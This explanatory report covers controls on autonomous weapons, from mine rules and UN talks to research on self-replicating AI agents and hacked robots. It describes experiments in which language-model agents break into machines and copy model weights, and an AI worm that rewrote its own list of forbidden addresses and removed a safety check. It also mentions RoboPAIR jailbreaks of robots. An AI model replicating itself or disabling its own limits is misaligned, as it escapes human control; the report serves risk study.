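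The strictest numerical limits apply to anti-personnel mines that an army scatters from a distance, such as by artillery or aircraft. At least 90 per cent of them must destroy themselves within 30 days. Each must also have a back-up that makes it harmless, so that no more than one in 1,000 of all the mines scattered still works after 120 days. If 10 per cent fail to destroy themselves, and the two mechanisms fail independently, the back-up has to work in 99 per cent of the mines that remain.

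The protocol distinguishes self-destruction from self-deactivation. A self-destruction mechanism must act at the right moment, for example by setting off the charge. Self-deactivation happens when an essential component, such as a battery, runs out irreversibly. Self-deactivation is especially relevant to a runaway weapon because it does not depend on software. If a drone's detonator relied on a sealed battery that lasts 30 days and cannot be recharged, the drone could not set off its charge after that, even if an intruder had rewritten its entire program. The drone could still fly, and the explosive would still need careful handling.

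These rules do not fit drones well. The protocol defines a mine as a munition placed on or near the ground or another surface that explodes because of the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. A drone waiting beside a road might meet this definition if it explodes when a truck comes near, but one that takes off to hunt for targets probably does not. The reliability standard also allows one in 1,000 weapons to stay live, so the number grows with the stock and would reach 1,000 for a million drones.

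### The American directive

The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires designers and testers to make sure that an autonomous weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and area that match what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon cannot do so, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before it continues. When jamming cuts the link, the weapon cannot receive that input, so it must stop.

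This rule might not have helped much in the farmland example. The drones attacked buses within the forty minutes and the strip of land that their commander had chosen, so limits on time and area would have kept the disaster local but not prevented it. Such limits are most useful against weapons that could otherwise keep operating for days or wander.

A weapon usually keeps to these limits because its software checks the time and its position against figures that somebody entered. An intruder who can change the target profile can probably change those figures too. The directive also calls for cybersecurity and anti-tamper mechanisms, which make tampering less likely, but it does not require a separate device to enforce the original limits if tampering succeeds. The directive is also a department's policy, which the department can rewrite, and it does not bind other armies.

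### The UN draft and the Red Cross position

The UN expert group on autonomous weapons, the GGE on LAWS, worked from a draft that its chair revised over several years. The version of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), would prohibit the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. It also says that states "should" keep the weapon within a defined perimeter and restrict the types of target, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements that the weapon can carry out by itself.

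The limits on duration and engagements would reduce the damage each weapon could do. However, the draft doesn't explicitly limit how many identical weapons, which could all have the same fault, an army may launch at once.

States should make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The "and/or" allows an army to provide only one of these safeguards. A drone with a recall command but no self-destruct mechanism would comply, even though jamming could make the recall useless. A drone that switched itself off after an hour would also comply, even if nobody could stop it during that hour.

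Under another measure, the system should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including by learning during the mission. This is the closest the draft comes to addressing a program that develops its own goal. The measure doesn't clearly cover an intruder who changes the parameters, since that is also human intervention. It is also unclear how it would apply if malicious software spread from one weapon to another and changed the second weapon's settings. The draft does not mention hacking, although under guiding principles that the same group adopted in 2019, states should consider it when they develop or acquire such weapons.

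The GGE on LAWS draft says that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not on machines". An altered program therefore cannot break the law or obey it. A rule can affect a runaway weapon only by changing what people do beforehand, when they design the weapon, choose its battery and decide where to launch it.

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by a Stockholm peace research institute and the Red Cross, sorts the possible controls into three kinds. Some restrict the weapon itself, by limiting its targets, time, area and effects or by adding a fail-safe. Others restrict the surroundings, for instance by using the weapon only where there are no civilians. The rest allow a person to supervise and intervene. Supervision fails when the link is down or the program no longer accepts commands. Keeping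 civilians away does not depend on the program, but it protects them only while the weapon stays in the area. Restrictions on the weapon itself still work when the program is out of control if they are part of the hardware, such as a small fuel tank or a power cut-off timer that the main computer cannot reach. Restrictions written in software are only as reliable as the rest of the program. The examples Turchin mentions, such as an instruction to switch off after ten hours or to stay inside a defined area, would therefore need separate hardware to enforce them.

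Boulanin and colleagues recommend that new rules focus on human obligations instead of technological fixes, so that the rules stay relevant as technology changes. That is sensible for a treaty meant to last decades. But if a weapon's program has been altered, a technical fix may be the only protection left, so a general duty to keep control would need to lead to specific hardware requirements. Armies may resist these because a weapon that reliably shuts itself down may do so in the middle of a battle, and the shutdown device adds weight, cost and another part that can fail.

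The International Committee of the Red Cross has long asked for limits on the duration, area and scale of use. In a working paper for the expert group's last session, ICRC (2026) also proposed banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, and limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature". These are objects such as tanks and radars, which are military in themselves, unlike a house or bridge that becomes a target because soldiers are using it.

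Such a rule could still limit an altered weapon if its sensors were specialised enough. A munition that can detect only radar signals cannot hunt people, whatever program it runs. A camera gives no such protection, because it can record a bus as well as a tank, and an intruder needs only to change the software's target.

### What governments agreed in 2026

The December draft changed before the expert group adopted it in September, with the agreement of nearly 130 countries according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). At a preparatory meeting the following week, according to the UN transcript, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been deleted. The limits in the December draft are therefore a guide to what governments discussed, but the adopted version may be weaker. The United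 Nations also recorded Turkey's view that the references to control and human judgement set no new legal standards and do not require constant human control.

The CCW's members then met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for a review conference. Before it began, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. This effort failed, according to *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times. The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 members can block a decision.

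The members adopted a two-year mandate that uses the word "develop" instead of "negotiate" because some delegations objected to the latter, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports. The experts will work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form the instrument should take, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). It could become a binding protocol like the one on mines, or remain a set of voluntary measures. Procedural disputes kept the conference from formally reviewing the existing protocols, including the one on mines, according to the same report.

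Opponents of a new treaty argue that existing law is enough. According to the United Nations, Russia told the preparatory meeting that the law of war already applies fully to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions, and that each state should choose its own methods of control. It added that such weapons could reduce the harm of war. The United States has also opposed a binding instrument, arguing that existing law is sufficient, Al-Monitor (2026) reported in March.

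Supporters answer that existing law leaves gaps in accountability, because it places duties on states and people while a machine selects the target. Austria warned that countries would otherwise develop many different interpretations, and said that another mandate only to discuss the issue would not settle the remaining disputes. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a committee of the UN General Assembly in October, according to Anews. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, was more hopeful about the outcome and said that a binding instrument was still possible.

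The supporters have the better argument on the narrow question of persistence. The law already forbids indiscriminate weapons, so launching one that is known to run out of control would be illegal today. But the general rule does not specify how soon a weapon has to stop or how often the stopping mechanism may fail. The mine protocol sets figures for both, which a laboratory can test. Drafting similar rules for drones would be harder, because an inspector can take a mine's fuse apart but may not be able to tell whether a later software update would remove a drone's time limit.

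A treaty would also have little direct effect on someone who builds a runaway weapon on purpose. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that armed groups and criminal organisations could increasingly obtain autonomous weapons that target people unless states prohibit such weapons. A ban might still help by leaving fewer of these weapons for others to steal, copy or take over.

If the experts cannot agree by 2028, supporters could take the matter to the General Assembly, where no single country can block a decision. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots suggested this before the conference. Governments also went outside the CCW to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997, after its consensus rule had kept the mine protocol weaker than many of them wanted. Most countries joined the ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

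## How a program copies itself between computers

In the farmland example, the drones' program becomes a wider danger only when it moves from the aircraft to the ground stations. Computer worms have long spread between machines without any artificial intelligence. More recently, researchers have shown that programs built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also copy themselves to other computers, though so far only in experiments that made this easier than it would be in the real world.

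### What every self-copying program has to do

A self-copying program has to find another computer it can reach, gain the ability to run software there, transfer its files and start the copy. The copy must then be able to repeat these steps. The program may gain access through a security flaw, a stolen password or the owner's permission, as when the owner of a drone fleet allows software updates.

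If any step fails, there is no new copy. For a single attempt,

chance of a working copy = find × access × transfer × start

where each term is the chance that the step succeeds once the earlier ones have. If each step works 80 per cent of the time, an attempt succeeds about 41 per cent of the time. A low success rate need not stop a program that can keep trying, however. With a 5 per cent chance per machine, 90 independent attempts give it a 99 per cent chance of making at least one copy.

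The formula leaves out the copies' ability to make more copies, which makes the program hard to stop. Shutting down the machine that holds the original doesn't end the spread, because any remaining copy can continue it. People have to find and remove all of them.

### Conficker and the persistence of simple worms

A conventional worm is a small program that carries its methods of attack with it. It usually depends on a wormable flaw, a security flaw that lets one compromised machine compromise the next automatically. As Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, a worm's designers choose in advance which flaws it will exploit, so repairing those flaws has been enough to interrupt the spread. But many owners repair them late. In 2017, the WannaCry worm encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers using a flaw for which a repair had been available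 for months.

Conficker shows that a worm can last without anyone directing it. It appeared in November 2008 and spread between Windows computers, mainly through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed about a month earlier. Each copy regularly checked a changing list of web addresses for new instructions. In 2009, a group of technology companies and researchers began registering those addresses before the worm's makers could use them. This largely cut the makers off from the worm, and they eventually abandoned it, but the copies remained on infected computers and kept searching for others to infect.

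| Date | Infected computers | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | About 9 million | Estimate by the security company F-Secure |
| 2011 | About 1.7 million | Computers on which Microsoft's security software found the worm |
| About 2015 | Nearly 1 million | Contacts with web addresses that defenders controlled |
| 2019 | About 500,000 | Press estimate |

These counts used different methods, so they show the decline only roughly. Researchers at Delft University of Technology, who produced the 2015 figure, found that people were cleaning infected computers more slowly than they were replacing computers that ran the old Windows XP system. National centres set up to help with the clean-up had no visible effect. Some internet providers may have seen little reason to act, since nobody was using the worm any more.

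As the Conficker worm showed, a program can outlive its operator's control by a decade without being intelligent. But Conficker ran on ordinary computers whose owners kept them powered and working, whereas an abandoned drone has no owner to maintain it. Conficker also couldn't gain new ways to spread after its makers lost contact with it, so the number of computers it could infect shrank as people updated or replaced them.

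### What a language model changes

A language model can act on a computer if people connect it to a harness, a program that runs the commands the model writes and sends back the results. The model and harness together are called an AI agent. To copy itself completely, an agent has to transfer its harness, its instructions and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers the model learned in training.

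An agent can examine an unfamiliar machine and try another approach if the first fails, so its makers don't need to choose the flaws in advance. Fixing a single flaw would stop WannaCry on a given computer, but an agent might find a different way in.

A language model is harder to copy than a conventional worm because it is much larger. The Conficker worm took up well under a megabyte, while the largest model that copied itself in Air, Volkov and colleagues' *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) takes up about 119 gigabytes, more than 100,000 times as much. Transferring it takes about 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a good speed for an office network, and 13 hours at 20 megabits per second, a plausible upload speed for a home. An alert defender could notice the transfer. The receiving machine also needs enough disk space to store the model and graphics processors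 with enough memory to run it, and few computers have both.

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI run their best models on their own servers, so an agent that uses one stops working if the company cuts off its access. To keep running independently, a program must be able to copy the model's weights along with itself. For now, this mostly limits it to open-weight models, which anyone can download.

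### Copying to a machine that is already open

The early experiments tested whether an agent could copy itself to a target computer and start the copy, but they gave the agent access to the target. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models to replicate themselves on the computer they were already using. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Meta's Llama 3.1-70B in five. The team had first seen a copy move between two computers on a local network, but repeated the work on one isolated machine for safety.

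Some failures were basic. In one trial, the agent suspected a software conflict and shut down its own model. In others, the Llama agent did not recognise that a copy needs a running model, and once started a dummy program in the model's place.

The group then tested 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). This time the copy had to run in a separate container, a kind of virtual computer, and the researchers supplied the credentials to access it. The systems had to work out the procedure themselves and install some missing software. Eleven succeeded at least once in ten trials, and the best succeeded seven times. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times.

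OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported that stronger models could complete only a few of the steps needed to self-replicate. Pan and colleagues argued that the companies' tests had not brought out the models' full abilities, and they published their own harness so that others could check. This seems a reasonable explanation for at least part of the difference, since the same model can do better with a better harness. But the companies also tested tasks that the Fudan agents did not face, such as obtaining a computer from a commercial provider.

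RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute released in April 2025, covered more of these tasks but scored them separately. Its 86 tasks, in 20 groups, test whether an agent can obtain money, computers and a model's weights, install the weights elsewhere and keep the copy running. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups, and on nine when counting only the hardest version of each. It had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

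These scores overstate how reliably the models succeed, because a model received credit for a task if any one of ten attempts succeeded. A model that succeeds in 7 per cent of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. RepliBench also never required a model to complete all the steps in one run, where failing any step would have ended the attempt.

Making a copy is also easier than making one that survives. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory gave 21 models and model variants the job of keeping a service running while an automated process kept shutting down its copies. The agents already had access to the cluster of computers. To succeed, an agent had to set up a separate installation that the process would not touch. Fourteen of the 21 never did so, and the best succeeded in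 70 per cent of trials. Many kept adding copies to the installation that the process was shutting down. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

### Breaking in as well as copying

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested break-in and copying together. They instructed an agent to break into a named computer and install a working model there. In the basic version of the test, both computers were containers on one server with graphics processors, and the target ran a web application with one security flaw. After the first instruction, the agent had to find the flaw, gain full control of the target, transfer the model and harness, and start the model, all without help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request, even if it could not attack another machine.

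| Agent's model | Gained full control | Then transferred the weights | Then got the copy to answer | Whole task | Whole task, refusals counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 of 36 | 8 of 36 | 2 of 8 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 of 37 | 32 of 37 | 6 of 32 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 35 of 36 | 35 of 35 | 29 of 35 | 81% | 72% |
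| Qwen3.5-122B | 30 of 47 | 9 of 30 | 9 of 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 48 | 27 of 28 | 16 of 27 | 33% | 27% |

Almost all of the Claude models' improvement was in transferring the weights and starting the copy. Even Opus 4, the oldest of the three, broke into the target in every run, so the target was too easy to show whether later versions were better at breaking in. OpenAI's models also improved, from no successes in 47 runs for GPT-5 to 12 in 36 for GPT-5.4, again excluding refusals.

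The researchers had the Claude and GPT agents install Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves, because the agents' own weights stayed on company servers. The 81 per cent for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install a weaker model. If that copy then attacked another machine, it would have only Qwen's abilities, and Qwen completed the task in only 19 per cent of runs.

Both Qwen models in the table copied their own weights, and the smaller one did better. But the samples are small. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of 48 runs, which is compatible with a true rate of about 22 to 47 per cent.

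### Copies that make further copies

Air and colleagues next tested whether a copy could repeat the process. They saved a machine's state after a successful run, then used the copy on it to attack a new target with a different flaw. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19 per cent at the first hop to 9 per cent at the second and 6 per cent at the third.

The agent gained full control of the target more often on later hops, in 94 per cent of second-hop runs and 96 per cent of third-hop runs, compared with 64 per cent of first-hop runs. The losses came after the break-in, when the agent had to hand over to a second agent, transfer the weights and start the model. Since the targets differed from hop to hop, it is hard to tell how much of the decline comes from repeated copying.

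Each of these rates assumes that the previous hop worked. If a program made one attempt at each hop and the three rates applied independently, it would complete the chain about once in 1,000 tries. A real worm could make many attempts at each hop, which would raise its chances considerably.

The team also ran a complete chain without saved states. Qwen3.6-27B started on a rented machine in Canada and copied itself to machines in the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. The researchers stopped the experiment there, but they report that the last copy was working and could have continued. The chain shows that repeated copying is possible, but it doesn't give a success rate.

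### How far the rates apply to real networks

The agents in the Palisade experiment were explicitly told to replicate, so the success rates measure ability and do not show whether an AI would choose to copy itself. The instructions also named the target. In the international chain, the researchers set up each machine so that the same name led to the next one. The agent therefore did not have to search the internet for a suitable host, and Air and colleagues think this search is probably the main obstacle to real replication.

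The targets were also easy to break into. Each had one simple flaw, and none had a web application firewall, a limit on repeated requests or a system for detecting intruders. Each application stored a login for the computer it ran on, which is rare in real systems. Without that login, an attacker would usually need several more steps.

For some models, the success rate depends heavily on whether refusals count as failures. Qwen3.5-122B refused the task in 77 of 124 runs at the first hop and in 327 of 421 at the third. The usual success rates exclude these runs, which is the right choice for estimating what a malicious programmer could do, since people can retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing. Counting refusals as failures gives lower rates, which are a better guide to an unaltered model.

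Every target also had data-centre graphics processors. Qwen3.5-122B ran on two Nvidia H100s, which together cost roughly 5 to 8 dollars an hour to rent, and Qwen3.6-27B ran on one A100, which costs roughly 1 to 2 dollars an hour. A small criminal group could afford these prices, but a program that spreads by breaking into computers has to find machines that already contain such chips, and only a small share of servers on the internet do.

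### Renting a computer or stealing one

Three months before the Palisade experiment, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) were more cautious in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to produce. They wrote that models at the time could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. They acknowledged that a model in at least one laboratory study had copied what it took to be its own weights to a new server, but they saw a large gap between such demonstrations and robust persistence.

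The two findings are largely compatible. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't have to pass an identity check, so the Palisade agents avoided one of the obstacles that the Safety Report describes. The models also differ. The results shown in the Safety Report come from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both much older than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released the month the report appeared.

The Safety Report now looks too cautious about transferring a model to an easy target and starting it there. Its doubts about persistence still hold, because the Palisade test ended when a copy answered a request. Nobody tried to remove the copies, and they did not have to survive for weeks on a defended network.

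### Smaller hosts

Most computers, and nearly all household devices, cannot run a capable language model. Guan and colleagues, at the universities of Toronto and Cambridge and other institutions, built an experimental worm that runs its model on infected computers with a suitable graphics processor. Copies on weaker machines send queries to those computers and act on the responses. The worm could therefore spread to devices that cannot run the model, but the copies on those devices depend on a connection to a computer that can.

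The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, each given a common weakness. In a week, it gained full control of 23.1 machines on average and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62 per cent of the network. (The paper also gives the share under the worm's control as 73.8 per cent, but 23.1 of 33 is 70 per cent. The higher figure matches 23.1 divided by 31.3, the number of weaknesses the worm identified.) The longest chain of copies had seven generations. Unlike the Palisade agents, the worm had no advance information about the network's layout, so it had to find its own targets.

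The AI-driven worm also read security notices during the attack, which let it exploit three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. Conficker could not have done this after its makers lost contact with it. According to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026), only 44 per cent of the AI-driven worm's individual attempts to exploit a weakness succeeded. Most failures came from faulty code it had written, but many copies working in parallel made up for them.

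One test result illustrates why limits on a weapon would need separate hardware to enforce them. The worm's code contained a list of network addresses it was not allowed to attack. Help Net Security reports that during the tests the worm found this list and rewrote it without being instructed to. It also removed a safety check that was making its copies crash. The worm still could not escape, because the researchers had placed further controls outside the virtual machines.

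The team published the paper while it was still under peer review. In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, Trevor Horwitz, security chief at TrustNet, said that real company networks are messier than laboratory ones, with inconsistent settings, old systems and security tools that would make spreading harder. He has a point, but old systems and inconsistent settings can also give an attacker weaknesses to use.

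In October 2026 Anthropic examined whether a worm could run without data-centre processors. Its researchers ran a mid-sized model across 15 television boxes that cost about 55 dollars each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. At that rate, an agent that needed 50,000 tokens to copy itself would take about a day and a half just to generate them. Anthropic expects such a worm to take days to make each copy, according to The Herald's *Anthropic warns of AI 'worms' spreading across smart gadgets* (2026).

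In a second experiment, a very large model, GLM-5.2, tried to install a much smaller one on eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But the researchers had deliberately left the devices open. GLM-5.2 also takes up more than a terabyte and ran on a separate server, and no smaller model completed the sequence without GLM-5.2's help. Tom's Hardware concludes that models small enough to fit on the devices cannot yet do the work.

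The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported in *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* that Anthropic predicted small models could close the gap with the larger one by the end of 2026. It also reported that success rates rose from 45 per cent to between 61 and 84 per cent when new copies received records of what earlier ones had done. If copies could pass on such records by themselves, later generations might improve, whereas in the Palisade tests they got worse. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, told The Herald that the findings matched other recent work but that nobody had independently verified them.

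### AI-driven attacks outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI-driven worm spreading by itself in the real world. In October, Giuseppe Serio, an executive at the vehicle security company Upstream, said in the Tom's Guide article *How AI worms could threaten cars and drones* that nobody had yet demonstrated one. According to 24 Chasa, Anthropic also said that fully autonomous, self-replicating AI did not yet exist.

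The closest known case is an attack agent that the security company Symantec discovered in the summer of 2026. Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service, and attackers tried to use it to run their agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* reports that the agent's instructions allowed it to take up to 100,000 actions without human approval, including searching for targets, breaking into them, installing software that mines cryptocurrency and reinfecting machines that had been cleaned.

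The agent had no model of its own and relied on AI services hijacked from other people. Its operators therefore didn't have to send a huge file to every victim, but the agent would stop working if the services' owners cut off its access. The decoy recorded the instructions without carrying them out, so the discovery is good evidence of what the attackers intended but weak evidence of what their agent could do. The report contains no evidence that the agent copied itself.

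For now, Horwitz expects attackers to use AI mainly to improve separate parts of an attack, such as choosing a flaw to exploit or writing deceptive messages. They have little need to wait for a fully independent AI worm, since a conventional worm can already spread widely among machines that share a flaw. A fleet of identical drones would be vulnerable in this way if the worm could get from office computers to the machines that control the drones.

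## How such a program could reach robots and weapons

To carry out the farmland scenario, a worm that has spread through an office network would still have to run on a machine that moves, control its movement, and make it find and kill people. News reports about "hacked robots" often don't distinguish between these steps. Researchers have run their own code on several commercial robots, and in one test an infected robot attacked a second one automatically. Malicious software has also reached computers that support armed drones. But there appears to be no public case of a program that spread to a weapon and then used it on anyone.

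### Running code, controlling movement and killing

An intruder who can run a program on a robot does not necessarily control its movements. A robot may have several computers, and the one that handles Wi-Fi or video may not control the motors. The program could still be dangerous. Giuseppe Serio, the vehicle security executive interviewed by Tom's Guide, points out that a worm could slow a robot's obstacle detection, or make the robot stop, just by using up its computing power.

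To control movement, the program has to send commands that the motors will carry out. This is fairly easy if the maker's software accepts orders such as "walk forward" and handles balance. It is harder if steering and braking have separate controllers with their own safety mechanisms, which Serio says is often the case.

To kill people deliberately, the program also needs sensors that can pick out a person, software to pursue that person, and a means of doing harm. A heavy robot can hurt someone without finding or pursuing them. Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes a researcher's warning that a humanoid weighing about 40 kilograms could do serious damage if an intruder disabled its collision detection and it walked into a child.

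Language models may make it easier to direct a robot once an intruder controls it. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* describes RoboPAIR, a project that used carefully written prompts to make robots controlled by language models accept harmful instructions, such as spying on people or placing explosives. The prompts had a high success rate when the researchers supplied the format of the robot's commands. An intruder could then give orders in ordinary language instead of writing control software. But a robot that will carry a package to a given spot may still be unable to follow a person who runs away.

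### UniPwn

On 20 September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw called UniPwn in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. It affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

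The flaw was in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up the robot's Wi-Fi. The connection was so poorly protected that anyone in range could run commands with full administrator rights. One flaw could affect four different machines because they share firmware, the built-in software that runs a device. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, traces all of Unitree's models to the same original code.

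Makris and Finisterre called the flaw wormable because an infected robot could scan for other Unitree robots nearby and take them over. Their published example only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum describes no test in which one robot infected another. Their inference was reasonable, since each robot has the radio needed to repeat the attack. But TechRadar notes that spread would depend on how far apart the robots are, how their owners have configured them, whether they run the same firmware and how quickly they receive fixes.

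Some of the robots were already in sensitive places. Police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing a Go2, and Makris said they ignored his attempts to warn them. AHA!'s *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from a hackers' group in Austin, Texas, describes a hypothetical attack in which someone takes over a robot at a hostage scene and walks it towards other robots to infect them. Nobody has reported such an attack.

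The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company said in July that a fix might take years. It then stopped answering. On 29 September, after the flaw had become public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked on 7 October and found that recent updates had not solved the problem.

It is still unclear whether every model is now safe. In May 2026, Posch (2026), in *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs*, showed the video-maker Benn Jordan running commands on a robot dog through its Wi-Fi password. This looks like the same kind of flaw, although his robot may have had old firmware. Unitree has probably closed the original way in on at least the G1. AHA! had tested UniPwn on that model's firmware up to version 1.4.4, and someone who attacked later versions needed a secret key specific to each robot.

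### UniBLEed

Olivier Laflamme got past the new key and published his findings as UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. Xakep's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that the flaws affect the G1 EDU, the education version of the humanoid, with firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2. Laflamme reproduced them on four robots. One of his attacks requires a network connection to the robot. The other starts over Bluetooth and gives the attacker full control of the computer that runs the motors, cameras and speaker.

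Unlike Makris and Finisterre, Laflamme also tested whether the attack could spread. After he compromised one G1, it automatically attacked another. This is the best public evidence that a program can pass from robot to robot, but his test used only two robots in the same room. Paganini notes that nobody knows how far a chain of infections would get in a warehouse or on a campus.

The attack originally depended on Unitree's online service, which gave a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. An attacker now needs an account linked to the target robot, or a key obtained earlier.

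That change probably hinders a worm more than it hinders a single determined attacker. An infected robot can no longer request the key to any stranger's robot it encounters, so the worm should not be able to spread beyond one owner's fleet. It might still spread within that fleet. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that an owner could still recover the key to a robot linked to their own account, so a worm that had stolen the account might be able to do the same.

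The flaws inside the robot also needed a firmware update. In the days after publication, The Hacker News could not confirm that any released version fixed them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported in December that Unitree had released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September. The update reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme had not checked this himself. The flaws therefore seem mostly fixed for owners who install updates. Laflamme praised the company's response this time, and Unitree paid him a reward of several thousand dollars.

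### A robot dog that armies use

Researchers study Unitree's robots partly because they are cheap and easy to buy, so the number of flaws found in them does not mean that other makers' robots are safer. On 27 July 2026, INCIBE reported three serious flaws in an American four-legged robot used by armed forces and security teams, in *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026). INCIBE's October 2025 advisory, *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), covered three other flaws in the same robot.

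One of the 2026 flaws is a missing password. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026), anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and operate its emergency stop. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes another flaw that would let an attacker on the local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. In December, INCIBE still listed no solution.

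The US Army has tested a Vision 60 robot carrying a rifle, so control of a Vision 60's movement is closer to a lethal capability than control of a Unitree humanoid. But the flaws that INCIBE describes give access to the robot's movement, sensors and emergency stop, not to a gun. An attacker would also first have to join the robot's own Wi-Fi network.

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, has collected similar flaws in a public database. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that of 255 entries specific to robots, 167 describe flaws that an attacker could exploit over a network without a login or any action by the user. Only 127 had a confirmed fix. The group judged that 81 could seriously affect people's physical safety. Because the entries are flaws that somebody chose to look for and publish, they do not show what share of all robots is vulnerable.

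### The virus at Creech

The best-known infection of military drone equipment happened in 2011 at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely flew armed Predator and Reaper drones. Wired magazine reported that October that a virus had infected computers in the ground control stations, recorded pilots' keystrokes, and kept coming back after technicians removed it, until they erased whole hard drives.

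The Air Force disputed part of this account, saying the program stole login details and was a nuisance rather than a threat to operations. Its technicians had found the program on portable hard drives that crews used to move data between computers. The infected machines belonged to a support network separate from the system pilots used to fly the aircraft. The Associated Press quoted an official who said criminals normally used such software to steal passwords from people who gamble or play games online.

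The Creech infection is strong evidence that an ordinary virus can get into a drone base even if nobody targets the base. The support network was not connected to the internet, but people carried the virus in on their drives. Because no aircraft is known to have changed course or fired as a result, the incident is only weak evidence that a virus could control weapons. If the Air Force's description is right, the virus did not get past the barrier between the support computers and the flight controls. But it was built to steal passwords, so the incident doesn't show whether the barrier would have stopped a program built to take over a drone.

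### Stuxnet

Stuxnet crossed from ordinary computers into the equipment they controlled. Security companies discovered it in 2010, after it had reached the Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control network had no internet connection. It probably entered on a removable drive or a contractor's computer. It then spread among Windows machines, searching for the software engineers use to program Siemens industrial controllers.

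When Stuxnet found controllers that ran a particular arrangement of motors, it changed the motors' speed while showing the plant's operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Stuxnet did this without outside instructions because its makers had written the attack into the program, which was about half a megabyte.

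Isolation and a different type of hardware therefore did not protect Natanz. But Stuxnet's makers had to know exactly which equipment they wanted to damage. Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by September 2010, but the program is known to have caused physical damage only at Natanz. Elsewhere it found no matching equipment, so it did nothing to the machinery.

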